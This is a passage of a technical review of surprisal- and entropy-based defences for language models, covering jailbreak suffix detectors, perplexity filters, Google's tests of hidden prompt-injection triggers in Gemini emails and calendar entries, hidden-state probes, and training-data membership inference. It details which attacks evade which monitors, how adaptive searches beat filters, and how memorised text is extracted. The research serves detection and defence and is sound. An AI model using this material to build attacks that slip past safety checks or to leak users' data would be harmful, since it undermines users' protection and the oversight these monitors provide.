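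Surprisal also has a theoretical advantage over entropy, at least for detecting gibberish. Page's method has optimality guarantees when its running total sums log-likelihood ratios. For a switch from the model's distribution to random tokens, the log-likelihood ratio at each token is the surprisal minus a constant, as in the formula near the start of this section. Entropy is only an indirect sign of such a switch, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues say their detector inherits no guarantee.

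The ablation does not test excess surprisal. The blog post that repeated the GPT-2 measurements reports it, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Normal text stayed around 0, while tokens in attack suffixes often scored between 0.5 and 1, or roughly 8 to 16 bits above the surprisal expected under GPT-2's predictions. These tokens were improbable even where those predictions were fairly confident. The post gives no detection rates, so it is unclear whether accumulating excess surprisal would detect attacks better than accumulating surprisal.

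Two other papers support following a score along the text. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computed entropy from the predictions at an intermediate layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Average entropy was similar for jailbreaks and safe prompts, but in jailbreaks the entropy tended to rise or fall steadily over the prompt. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* used a learned version of CUSUM to find where a model starts making things up. In the cases it caught, the method took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onset. At the same rate of false alarms, a detector that scored each token separately took 31.

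### Deciding when to run a costlier classifier

The change-point detector needs little extra computation because it uses probabilities the model already computes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore propose using it to decide which prompts need a slower check. Their example is LLaMA Guard, a separate language model from Meta that takes about half a second to judge whether a prompt is unsafe. They ran the two together on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks with a suffix.

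The first version of LLaMA Guard had an F1 of 0.81 by itself. When it read only the prompts that the detector passed on, its F1 was 0.82 and it read 42% fewer prompts, which saved a little over an hour of computing time. The second version read 34% fewer prompts, and its F1 stayed at 0.73. These are the largest reductions that left F1 unchanged to two decimals. At the thresholds with the highest F1, the reductions were 22% for the first version and 17% for the second. Windowed perplexity gave reductions of 18% and 14%, but the harmless prompts in this test had deliberately high perplexities, which puts it at a disadvantage.

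The first version's F1 was unchanged because higher precision offset a fall in recall from 0.85 to 0.82, or about 20 more missed attacks. A bigger problem is harmful requests without a suffix, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe have about the same entropy as ordinary ones. The detector would let many of them through, and LLaMA Guard, which exists to catch such requests, would never check them. The test doesn't measure this problem because all its attacks had suffixes. An operator who also worries about plainly worded harmful requests can't safely skip the classifier just because the entropy detector finds nothing.

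### Weak points of the detector

The detector has a high false-positive rate. In a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B, with three attack methods and harmless prompts again matched for perplexity, it caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts at the threshold with the best F1. A 15-token window caught 82% and flagged 37%. Both false-positive rates are too high for refusing prompts automatically, although the matched prompts are harder to tell from attacks than normal traffic is. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks and set new thresholds, the detector's false-positive rate fell to 18% and the window's rose to 99%.

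The cumulative sum's advantage over windows also disappears on unfamiliar attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using some attack methods and tested on one they had left out. Depending on how many methods they included, the average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 for the cumulative sum and 0.47 to 0.51 for the best window. Both scores are low partly because each test had far more harmless prompts than attacks, but the comparison between them is fair. The cumulative sum still ranked prompts about as well as windows did, as measured by AUROC.

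Results also depend on the slack, $k$. Raising $k$ from 0 to 0.5, which should make the detector ignore small harmless drifts, lowered F1 on every model and put it below that of the best window on both Vicuna models. Setting $k$ to −0.5 raised F1 on every model, to between 0.81 and 0.86. But a negative slack adds to the total at every token, even when entropy is at its baseline, so long harmless prompts become more likely to trigger an alarm.

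All of these tests placed the attack at the end of the user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave to future work attacks at the start of a message and attacks hidden in web pages or other retrieved documents. Retrieved documents are likely to be difficult, because even harmless ones may differ in entropy from the system prompt, and they make a change of source in the middle of the input normal. An attacker who knows about the detector could also search for suffixes that keep entropy steady, as earlier attackers learned to keep perplexity low.

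## Does fluent manipulation leave a trace in the probabilities?

Perplexity filters and the change-point detector flag text that is hard to predict. An attack written in plain, well-formed sentences has little that they can flag, because manipulative text can be easy to predict.

### Wording, meaning and source

An assistant with access to a mailbox might read the sentence "Please forward the March invoices to our new accountant." If the user typed it, the assistant should forward them. If it appears in a stranger's email that the user only wanted summarised, obeying it could send private documents to a thief. Security researchers call an instruction planted in retrieved content an indirect prompt injection. Because the words are the same in both cases, a filter that scores the sentence by itself assigns the same perplexity each time, and its AUROC for telling the cases apart is exactly 0.5.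 Scoring the sentence in its context would change the probabilities, but probably not by much, since emails often contain requests.

Whether the request is harmful is a separate question. Forwarding invoices is harmless in itself. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that even a model that never produces harmful content could follow injected instructions because they look legitimate. In a jailbreak, the instruction does come from the user, and the problem is what it asks for. A detector built for injections can miss almost all harmful requests. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI classifier tuned on injection patterns stopped only 0.58% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which contain no such patterns.

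Attackers also have about $2^{80}$ fluent strings of 20 tokens to choose from, by the estimate in the previous section. Some of those strings will be instructions that work against the user or the developer, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions written in ordinary text. Attackers can therefore adapt to a perplexity filter by using fluent text.

### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

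In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six input-side defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested the perplexity filter with 100 jailbreak prompts, most from public sources, on each model at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter, which scored windows of 10 tokens, flagged nothing at any threshold, though 346 of the records were successful attacks.

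They report that the attacks' perplexity was at or below the range of harmless prompts, whereas the filter is designed to flag high perplexity. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the attacks would therefore flag most harmless traffic too. Length may be part of the reason. In another of the audit's tests, deleting half of each prompt removed 198 tokens on average, so the prompts averaged about 400 tokens, and in a long coherent text the earlier sentences make the later ones easier to predict. Many ordinary requests are only a few words long, and very short prompts had some of the highest perplexities in Alon and Kamfonas's data.

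The result is partly true by definition, because Pratap and colleagues define this class of jailbreak as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, which a perplexity filter could hardly catch. The audit adds evidence that these prompts, which nobody had to adapt to the filter, circulate publicly and still work on some current models.

The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 3,000 records. The filter scores the prompt and not the reply, so the result of zero detections rests on only 100 prompts and is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. Granite 4.1 accounts for 260 of the 346 successes and Phi-4 for another 55, while two models never complied. The audit gives no perplexity values for the attacks or the harmless prompts, so the size of the difference between them is unknown.

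Some of the audit's figures are hard to reconcile. Phi-4 complied with 24% of the prompts without a defence and 11% with the filter, but the filter detected nothing, so it can't have caused the drop. The audit also reports that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records, without explaining how this fits with zero detections. The heuristic may have blocked some attacks, or the replies may have varied between runs.

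### Instructions hidden in emails and calendar entries

Google tested the filter on content that Gemini retrieves for a user. In the first set of tests, published in May 2025, the user asked for a summary of an email containing hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Google calls this hidden text a trigger. It generated the triggers with three automated search methods. Beam Search produces a string of unreadable tokens, while Actor-Critic and TAP produce ordinary language. The filter scored only the retrieved email, so the rest of the conversation couldn't dilute the trigger's effect on the score.

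On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the filter caught 75% of the gibberish triggers with no false positives. On the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught 69% at a false-positive rate of 1%. With windows of 20 tokens, it caught 81% with no false positives and 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%. But it caught none of the ordinary-language triggers on either model. These percentages probably come from few triggers, because the unrounded figure for Pro, 68.75%, is 11 out of 16, and each search produced fewer than 20 triggers in Google's initial tests of the next model, Gemini 2.0.

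For its tests of defences on Gemini 2.0, Google moved the trigger to a calendar entry and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless content, a rate it still considers high. The table shows how often the best trigger from each search leaked the passport number undetected. "Adapted" means the search ran with the defence in place. The last two columns are for a different defence, which checks the model's action against the user's request.

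| Search | No defence | Perplexity filter, not adapted | Perplexity filter, adapted | Request check, not adapted | Request check, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic (ordinary language) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TAP (ordinary language) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Beam Search (gibberish) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 97.8% success rate for gibberish does not contradict the 75% detection rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two figures come from different models and scenarios, and they also measure different things. The detection rate is the share of triggers that the filter caught, while the success rate is for the best trigger that got past it, and an attacker needs only one. If a filter caught each of 16 triggers independently with probability 0.75, at least one would get through 99% of the time.

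Two of the three searches did worse when adapted to the filter, even though an attacker who knows about the filter could still use the old triggers. Google suspects that the filter hinders the search without making the model safer. A search improves its candidates by comparing how well they do, and a defence can make that feedback noisy or abrupt. If a blocked candidate is scored only as a failure, for example, the search gets no information about how close that candidate came to working. It may then settle on a weaker trigger than a search against the undefended model would find. The higher figure in each row (75.0%, 99.8% and 97.8%) is therefore the better estimate of the risk, though a stronger search might find a higher one.

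Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore hidden instructions. In the same calendar scenario, with no other defence, the success rate of Beam Search, the kind of attack a perplexity filter is best at catching, fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to zero. The success rate of TAP, the kind the filter can't catch, fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

### Checking the action instead of the text

The request check did far better than the perplexity filter because it doesn't depend on how fluent the trigger is. A separate model receives the user's request and the action Gemini proposes, but not the retrieved content, and checks whether the request makes the action plausible. For example, writing a passport number into a meeting invitation is implausible if the user asked for a summary of the invitation.

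This check fails when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. If the user asks the assistant to forward work emails, a hidden instruction might change only the address, and the action would still look plausible. The check may also block legitimate actions that seem unrelated to the request, and Google did not measure how often this happens.

A classifier that read the retrieved email itself had the opposite problem, flagging 82% of harmless emails on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had built it on a model tuned to recognise unsafe content, although the task was to identify the source of the text. The harmless emails were spam, which may resemble the content the model was tuned to flag.

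### Harmless text that scores like an attack

Many of Alon and Kamfonas's high scores came from code, mathematics and foreign text. Google lists web links as naturally high in perplexity too, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues list technical documentation and specialist jargon. Google warns that there may be no single threshold or window length that suits every topic. A filter may therefore flag a harmless error log and let a fluent attack through.

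Better language models can't remove all of these false alarms. Suppose a link ends in a random identifier of 22 characters, each drawn from 64 possibilities. The identifier contains 22 × 6 = 132 bits, so no model's surprisal can average less than that. If the tokeniser splits it into 11 tokens, they average 12 bits each, and a 10-token window over them has a perplexity of about 4,100. That is well above the cut-off of 997 that Alon and Kamfonas found best for whole prompts.

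Excess surprisal might help distinguish links from gibberish suffixes. If the model expects a random string in a link, both surprisal and entropy are high, so the excess is small, but tokens in gibberish suffixes often have a large excess. Neither Google nor the audit tested this, and it would not help detect fluent attacks.

Setting a separate threshold for each language would reduce false alarms on text in languages that were rare in the training data, but the operator would need enough harmless text in each language to set its threshold.

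### Probabilities from the middle of the network

*What Intermediate Layers Know* found a steady rise or fall in entropy in jailbreaks. This entropy is calculated from probabilities at an intermediate layer, not the model's final output. The paper gets these probabilities by applying the output layer to an earlier hidden state, and it measures the trend with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between entropy and position.

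Suppose four positions have entropies of 3.0, 2.5, 2.7 and 1.0. Entropy falls from the earlier position to the later one in five of the six pairs and rises in one, so τ is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. It would be −1 if entropy fell at every step and +1 if it rose at every step. τ does not depend on the average entropy.

The paper compared harmful requests with ordinary ones on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The entropy trend separated the two groups best at intermediate layers and less well at the final layer, which perplexity filters use. This is evidence that harmful meaning can leave a trace in a model's predictions even when overall uncertainty looks normal. In harmful prompts, entropy tends to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so an operator needs labelled examples to find the direction for each model. The trend was also worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones written in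 a similar style, which suggests that it partly follows style. The paper presents the trend as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector.

Adding up a score for harmful meaning over a conversation can miss attacks. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that ran a cumulative sum over how harmful each turn looked. In 6,000 four-turn conversations, it raised an alarm in 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the other conversations. The individual turns looked harmless, so there was little evidence to accumulate.

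*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes detecting injected text by combining changes in perplexity along a document with a change-point test. It also proposes labeling every piece of text with its source. The paper tests neither idea. A related detector that looks for a change in writing style had a perfect F1 on artificial documents made for the purpose, but its F1 was zero on 50 new documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections.

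### Do hidden states show where an instruction came from?

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. Developers can train one to detect when an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) has just read an injected instruction. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. By that definition, "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop" in an email is not an injection, because it is meant for a human reader.

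Their standard probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on six open models. But a classifier that used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts, and nothing from the model, reached 0.91 to 0.98. In the usual test data, injections appear at predictable points in the conversation and make the retrieved text longer.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also retrained the probes with harmless examples of both kinds. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models, first in applications that the probes had seen in training and then in new ones:

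| Test case | Standard probe, seen | Retrained probe, seen | Standard probe, new | Retrained probe, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in attack formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text, no formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The last row is the most relevant to fluent manipulation. In familiar applications, the retrained probe caught nearly all plain-text attacks, which suggests that hidden states contain information about an instruction that the instruction's perplexity does not. Some of this success may come from the attacker's bank account or email address, which the test reuses within each application. In new applications, where those details differ, the probe missed 42% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold.

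Other hidden-state detectors need adjusting to new settings too. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares a prompt's hidden states with those of known attacks and harmless prompts. On one model, resetting only the threshold raised the F1 score on text from 0.62 to 0.79. The detector also treats jailbreaks and injections as one class, so the operator can't tell from an alarm whether the problem is the prompt's meaning or its source.

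### Detecting an injection or its effect

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran five methods on the same prompts, with 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless controls for each of two open models. PIShield is a probe trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones. J-Lens translates hidden states into words, which here reveal attack-related concepts. The exposure probe predicts whether an agent has just read an injection. Role Confusion measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system instruction inside the model, and Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. The AUROCs, split by whether the attack worked, were:

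| Method | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong signal and is easy for the model to reject. The other three were better at detecting attacks that worked, perhaps because they measure how the untrusted text affects the reply.

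Differences in wording could also explain part of this pattern. To get enough successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions, all made with the same recipe. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a method might respond to their shared wording. But they make up only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large, so the shared wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

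Google tested Attention Tracker on Gemma 2, a smaller model than the Gemini 1.5 used to test the perplexity filter, so the two methods can be compared only roughly. At a threshold that favoured detection, Attention Tracker caught 87% of gibberish triggers and 69% of those that Actor-Critic wrote in ordinary language. The perplexity filter had missed all triggers of the second type. However, Attention Tracker's false-positive rate at that threshold was 10%, far too high for blocking emails automatically.

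## How is low surprisal used to tell whether a text was in the training data?

While unusually high surprisal can point to an attack or an unfamiliar kind of text, unusually low surprisal can mean that the model has seen the text before. Researchers have used low surprisal to look for copyrighted books in undisclosed training data and to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions.

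Pretraining minimises the surprisal of the training text. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, write out the effect of one training example on the logits $z_v$ at a position:

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = x_t]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the logit of the token that came next and lowers the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the third comes next. A step of size 0.1 taken directly on the logits raises that token's probability to 0.27, and its surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1.88. Real training changes weights that all texts share, so the step also makes similar texts more predictable, and later steps on other texts can undo part of the drop in surprisal.

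Training on a text usually lowers its surprisal only slightly. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) report in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on other text, even after about 12 passes through the data. Many later models train on most texts only once. If unseen text averages 4 bits per token, a 10% drop is 0.4 bits. Surprisal differs by much more than that between kinds of text, so a cut-off on raw surprisal mostly separates easy-to-predict text from hard-to-predict text. Better methods try to estimate how surprising the text would have been if the model had never trained on it.

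### Membership and memorisation

Membership inference asks only whether a text was in the training data. Memorisation is a stronger property. Carlini and colleagues call a string $s$ of $N$ tokens extractable if some prefix $c$ makes it the model's most likely continuation:

$$s = \arg\max_{s' :\, |s'| = N} p(s' \mid c)$$

A string is called $k$-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most $k$ training documents. An extractable licence that appears on thousands of web pages meets this definition only for a large $k$. It is much more worrying when a model memorises a private phone number from a single page, which meets the definition for $k = 1$.

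*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that if a text can be extracted from a model, the model memorised it, so it was in the training data, but a text can be in the training data without being extractable. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models on known data and found cases where a plain loss test identified training texts with a score of 0.97 even though none of the data could be extracted. The same test failed on the average training text once the dataset was large enough relative to the model.

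Training on a passage can make its membership detectable without making the passage extractable. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) measures extraction by the number of attempts needed to produce a text at least once with a given probability. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole passage in about 0.5% of attempts, so about 134 attempts give an even chance of producing it at least once. If training has only lowered the surprisal from 4 bits per token to 3.6, the chance per attempt is $2^{-180}$, and the model will practically never produce the passage. But the total surprisal has fallen by 20 bits, which could reveal membership to someone who knew what the surprisal would have been without training on the passage.

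### Loss alone, and comparison with compressed size

The simplest score is mean surprisal, which researchers in this field usually call the loss. Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 200,000 samples and looked at those with the lowest perplexity. They found the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site. Most of the other low-perplexity samples were false positives, typically one repeated phrase, like the pasted string discussed earlier.

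Their first correction divides by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common file compressor:

$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{\bar{s}(x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the compressed size in bits, and a low score suggests memorisation. As in the complexity correction for images, the assumption is that compressed size reflects how easy a text is, whatever the model has seen. Suppose a repeated phrase averages 0.1 bits per token and compresses to 300 bits, while a memorised contact list averages 0.3 bits and compresses to 6,000. The phrase has the lower surprisal, but the list has the lower ratio, 0.00005 against 0.00033. Because the ratio divides a mean by a total, it also favours long texts. That did no harm here, as every sample had 256 tokens.

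Carlini and colleagues compared six scores on samples generated in three ways. For each combination they checked 100 high-ranking candidates, first by web search and then against GPT-2's training data with the help of its developers. The table gives the number that were memorised:

| Score | Empty prompt | Empty prompt, high starting temperature | Short web snippet as prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
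| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Ratio to the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Ratio to medium-sized GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Ratio to small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |

The window score is the reverse of the one used against attack strings, since it is based on the most predictable stretch of text. All of these figures concern GPT-2's own output, which was often memorised, so they don't show how well the scores detect ordinary members of the training set. Measured precision also depends on how memorisation is checked. At the lowest threshold in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which later used the same ratio, more than 30% of the flagged outputs were memorised according to manual web searches, but only 15% according to exact matches in the researchers' own collection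 of text.

### Comparison with a reference model

A second language model can take the compressor's place, much as a base model did in the test for unfamiliar text. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, give the usual likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

A high ratio suggests that the text was in the target model's training data. This assumes that the reference model's surprisal on the text is about what the target's would have been had it not trained on that text.

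The ideal reference model would have the same design as the target and be trained on similar data, but without the text in question. Outsiders rarely have such a model, so they often use a smaller one from the same family. Carlini and colleagues expected a smaller model to memorise fewer rare texts, and their results fit this. Comparisons with the two smaller versions of GPT-2 led them to 13 and 10 memorised strings of random-looking characters, while comparison with the text's compressed size led to one. If the reference model has memorised the text too, its surprisal will also be low, and the comparison won't single the text out.

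Other methods compare the text's surprisal with that of altered copies, rather than using a second model. The copies are put in lower case or have a few words changed. The comparison is based on the assumption that a model is unusually confident about the exact wording it trained on. One detector of machine-written text uses the same comparison.

### The least predictable tokens

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a correction that needs only the target model. Most tokens in any text are easy, so they say little about membership. Min-K% keeps the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

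$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{t \in M_k} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $M_k$ is the set of those tokens. The assumption is that an unseen text contains a few outliers that the model finds very improbable, and that a text from the training data has fewer of them. A score closer to zero suggests membership. Shi and colleagues chose $k = 20$ after trying five values on one model.

A ten-token text might have log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.3, −0.2, −4.0, −0.5, −0.1, −2.0, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, with a mean of −0.8. The Min-20% score is the mean of the lowest 20%, here −4.0 and −2.0, so it is −3.0. If training had raised these two to −2.4 and −1.2 and left the others unchanged, the mean would be −0.56 and the Min-20% score −1.8. The Min-20% score changes five times as much because it averages over two tokens instead of ten. Random variation in those two tokens also has five times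 the effect, so the method helps only if the low-probability tokens contribute a larger share of the signal than of the noise.

### Standardising each token

A low probability can mean that the model expected something else or that it had no strong expectation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, separate the two cases by standardising each log-probability before choosing the lowest $k$%:

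$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own distribution at that position. Since $\mu_t$ is the negative entropy, the numerator is the negative of the excess surprisal.

The token with a log-probability of −4.0 in the example has a probability of 0.018. Here are two contexts in which it could have occurred:

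| Model's prediction | $\mu_t$ | $\sigma_t$ | $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 tokens, including this one, at 0.018 each, and about 500 at 0.001 each | −5.47 | 1.45 | +1.0 |
| One other token at 0.91, and five, including this one, at 0.018 each | −0.45 | 1.13 | −3.1 |

Min-K% treats the two cases alike, but standardisation distinguishes them. In the first context, the token is about as likely as any other, which is compatible with the text having been in the training data. In the second, the model gave a different token a high probability, which is evidence that the text was not in the training data.

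The underlying assumption is that training makes each training token a local peak of the model's distribution. Zhang, Sun and colleagues derive this for continuous data from the training objective, and they checked it by altering single pixels in an image generator's training images. The argument is an analogy for text, because a token has no neighbouring values.

Memorisation lowers entropy as well as surprisal, so a memorised token can have a $z_t$ close to zero. The method can still work because it averages the lowest values in a text, which are strongly negative if the text is unseen but stay near zero if it is memorised.

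### The effect of an unfamiliar prefix

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RECALL*, compare the text's log-likelihood with and without a prefix $P$ made of texts known not to be in the training data:

$$\text{ReCaLL}(x) = \frac{\log p(x \mid P)}{\log p(x)}$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio exceeds 1 if the prefix makes the text less probable. Suppose a prefix changes one text's log-likelihood from −200 to −210 and another's from −300 to −294. The ratios are 1.05 and 0.98, so the first text is more likely to have been in the training data. This test assumes that unseen context lowers a text's log-likelihood more if the model has already learned that text. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prefix acts somewhat like a small amount of further training, but this is their interpretation of the pattern they found, and they do not derive it.

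The AUROC depends heavily on the choice of prefix. On 32-word texts with Pythia 12B, it was 0.88 when all texts shared one fixed prefix. When each text had its own prefix, it was 0.74 with the prefixes most similar to the texts and 0.57 with the least similar. Xie and colleagues think different prefixes shift the scores, so no single cut-off works for all the texts.

### Word frequency

Common words get high probabilities whether or not the model has seen the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an unseen text full of words like "boys" and "great", which gets a Min-K% score of −0.88, and a training text with "erudite" and "conundrum", which gets −2.94. Min-K% ranks them the wrong way round. Their method, DC-PDD, weights each token by its rarity in a large public corpus $D'$:

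$$\alpha_t = \min\bigl(-p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\log p_{D'}(x_t),\; a\bigr)$$

The score is the average of $\alpha_t$ over the first occurrence of each token, since models predict repeated words more easily. With natural logarithms and no cap, a token predicted with probability 0.5 contributes 2.3 if it makes up 1% of the corpus and 5.8 if it makes up 0.001%. The assumption is that a model that confidently predicts a rare word is more likely to have seen the text in training.

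The cap $a$ keeps a few tokens from dominating the score, but it can also change what the score measures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.01 for two of three benchmarks. A token that makes up 0.001% of the corpus then reaches the cap at a probability of about 0.0009, and one that makes up 1% reaches it at 0.002. This makes the score close to the share of tokens to which the model did not assign an extremely low probability, which is similar to the idea behind Min-K%.

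### The gap to the model's first choice

The gradient at the start of this section pushes down hardest on the likeliest wrong token. Kwak and Kim infer that training should close the gap between the model's first choice and the token that came next. Gap-K% measures it directly:

$$g_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \max_v \log p(v \mid x_{<t})}{\sigma_t}$$

In the two contexts in the table above, $g_t$ is 0 and −3.5. The method then averages $g_t$ over a few neighbouring tokens, because models tend to memorise phrases rather than isolated words. Finally, it takes the mean of the lowest 20% of these averages.

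The evidence from any single token is weak. With Pythia 12B, 35.5% of tokens in training texts and 39.9% in other texts lay more than three standard deviations below the model's first choice. An ablation on the same model suggests that the smoothing matters more than the gap from the first choice. Min-K%++ had an AUROC of 0.726, which fell to 0.723 when the first choice replaced the mean, rose to 0.738 when only the smoothing was added, and rose to 0.748 with both changes.

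### The original results

Most of these methods became known for their results on WikiMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 2017 count as members, because many models trained on Wikipedia, and pages created after the start of 2023 count as non-members. MIMIR instead takes both groups from the Pile, a public collection on which the Pythia models trained, so its members and non-members resemble each other closely. The books benchmark uses 512-word passages and takes its non-members from books published in 2023. The table gives each method's AUROC from the paper that introduced it, alongside the AUROC of perplexity in the same test. The WikiMIA averages cover different sets of models.

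| Method | Benchmark | Model | AUROC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | WikiMIA, original and paraphrased | Average of five | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Min-K% | Books | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Min-K%++ | WikiMIA, 32 words | Average of five | 0.783 | 0.665 |
| Min-K%++ | MIMIR | Pythia 12B | 0.587 | 0.549 |
| ReCaLL | WikiMIA, 32 words | Average of six | 0.901 | 0.659 |
| ReCaLL | MIMIR | Pythia 12B | 0.565 | 0.549 |
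| DC-PDD | Books | GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 0.725 | 0.635 |
| DC-PDD | Chinese patents | Baichuan 13B | 0.699 | 0.608 |
| DC-PDD | WikiMIA | LLaMA 13B | 0.697 | 0.678 |
| Gap-K% | WikiMIA, 32 words | Average of five | 0.778 | 0.657 |

The benchmark affects the result more than the method does. ReCaLL's AUROC falls from 0.90 on WikiMIA to 0.57 on MIMIR. *RECALL* built its prefix from the benchmark's own non-members, which on WikiMIA are recent articles, so the prefix may just help the model predict other recent articles. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) suggests that Min-K%'s assumption about outliers may hold only when members and non-members come from different periods. *CheckMIABench* (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.50 for Min-K% and Min-K%++ on a clean split of Pythia's training data.

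Standardisation also helps some models more than others. On 32-word WikiMIA texts, it raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.85 for LLaMA 13B but only from 0.63 to 0.67 for Mamba 1.4B. For LLaMA 13B, subtracting the entropy without dividing by the standard deviation gave 0.77, so excess surprisal accounts for about half of the gain. Post-training makes training texts harder to detect. On a newer version of WikiMIA, Gap-K% scored 0.84 on the base version of LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.77 on the post-trained version. For Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.78 and 0.66.

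Shi and colleagues applied their cut-off to 100 books from Books3, a collection containing copyrighted books. It marked more than half of the passages as training data in nearly 90% of the books. They consider this strong evidence that GPT-3 trained on those books. But they had set the cut-off using books that ChatGPT was already known to have memorised, which are easier to detect than ordinary training texts. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran Min-K% on the same benchmark with the other GPT-3 model, the method's AUROC was 0.64 instead of 0.88.

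In another experiment, Shi and colleagues controlled membership themselves by training LLaMA 7B further on 27 million tokens of web text mixed with 200 examples from each of four benchmarks. They held back 200 other examples from each. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for perplexity, so the correction added little. At a learning rate ten times lower, Min-K%'s AUROC on questions from BoolQ fell from 0.91 to 0.64. Repeating an example made it easier to detect. Adding more web text also made the benchmark examples easier to detect, probably because they stood out more. In a similar test with news articles, however, adding more news made individual articles harder to detect.

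### Single tokens and reconstructed text

One score for a whole text can hide which part of it the model remembers. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, compute a score at each position from the target's distribution $p_\theta$ and the average distribution $\bar{p}$ of reference models:

$$I_t = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_t)}{\bar{p}(x_t)} + \mathrm{KL}(\bar{p}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

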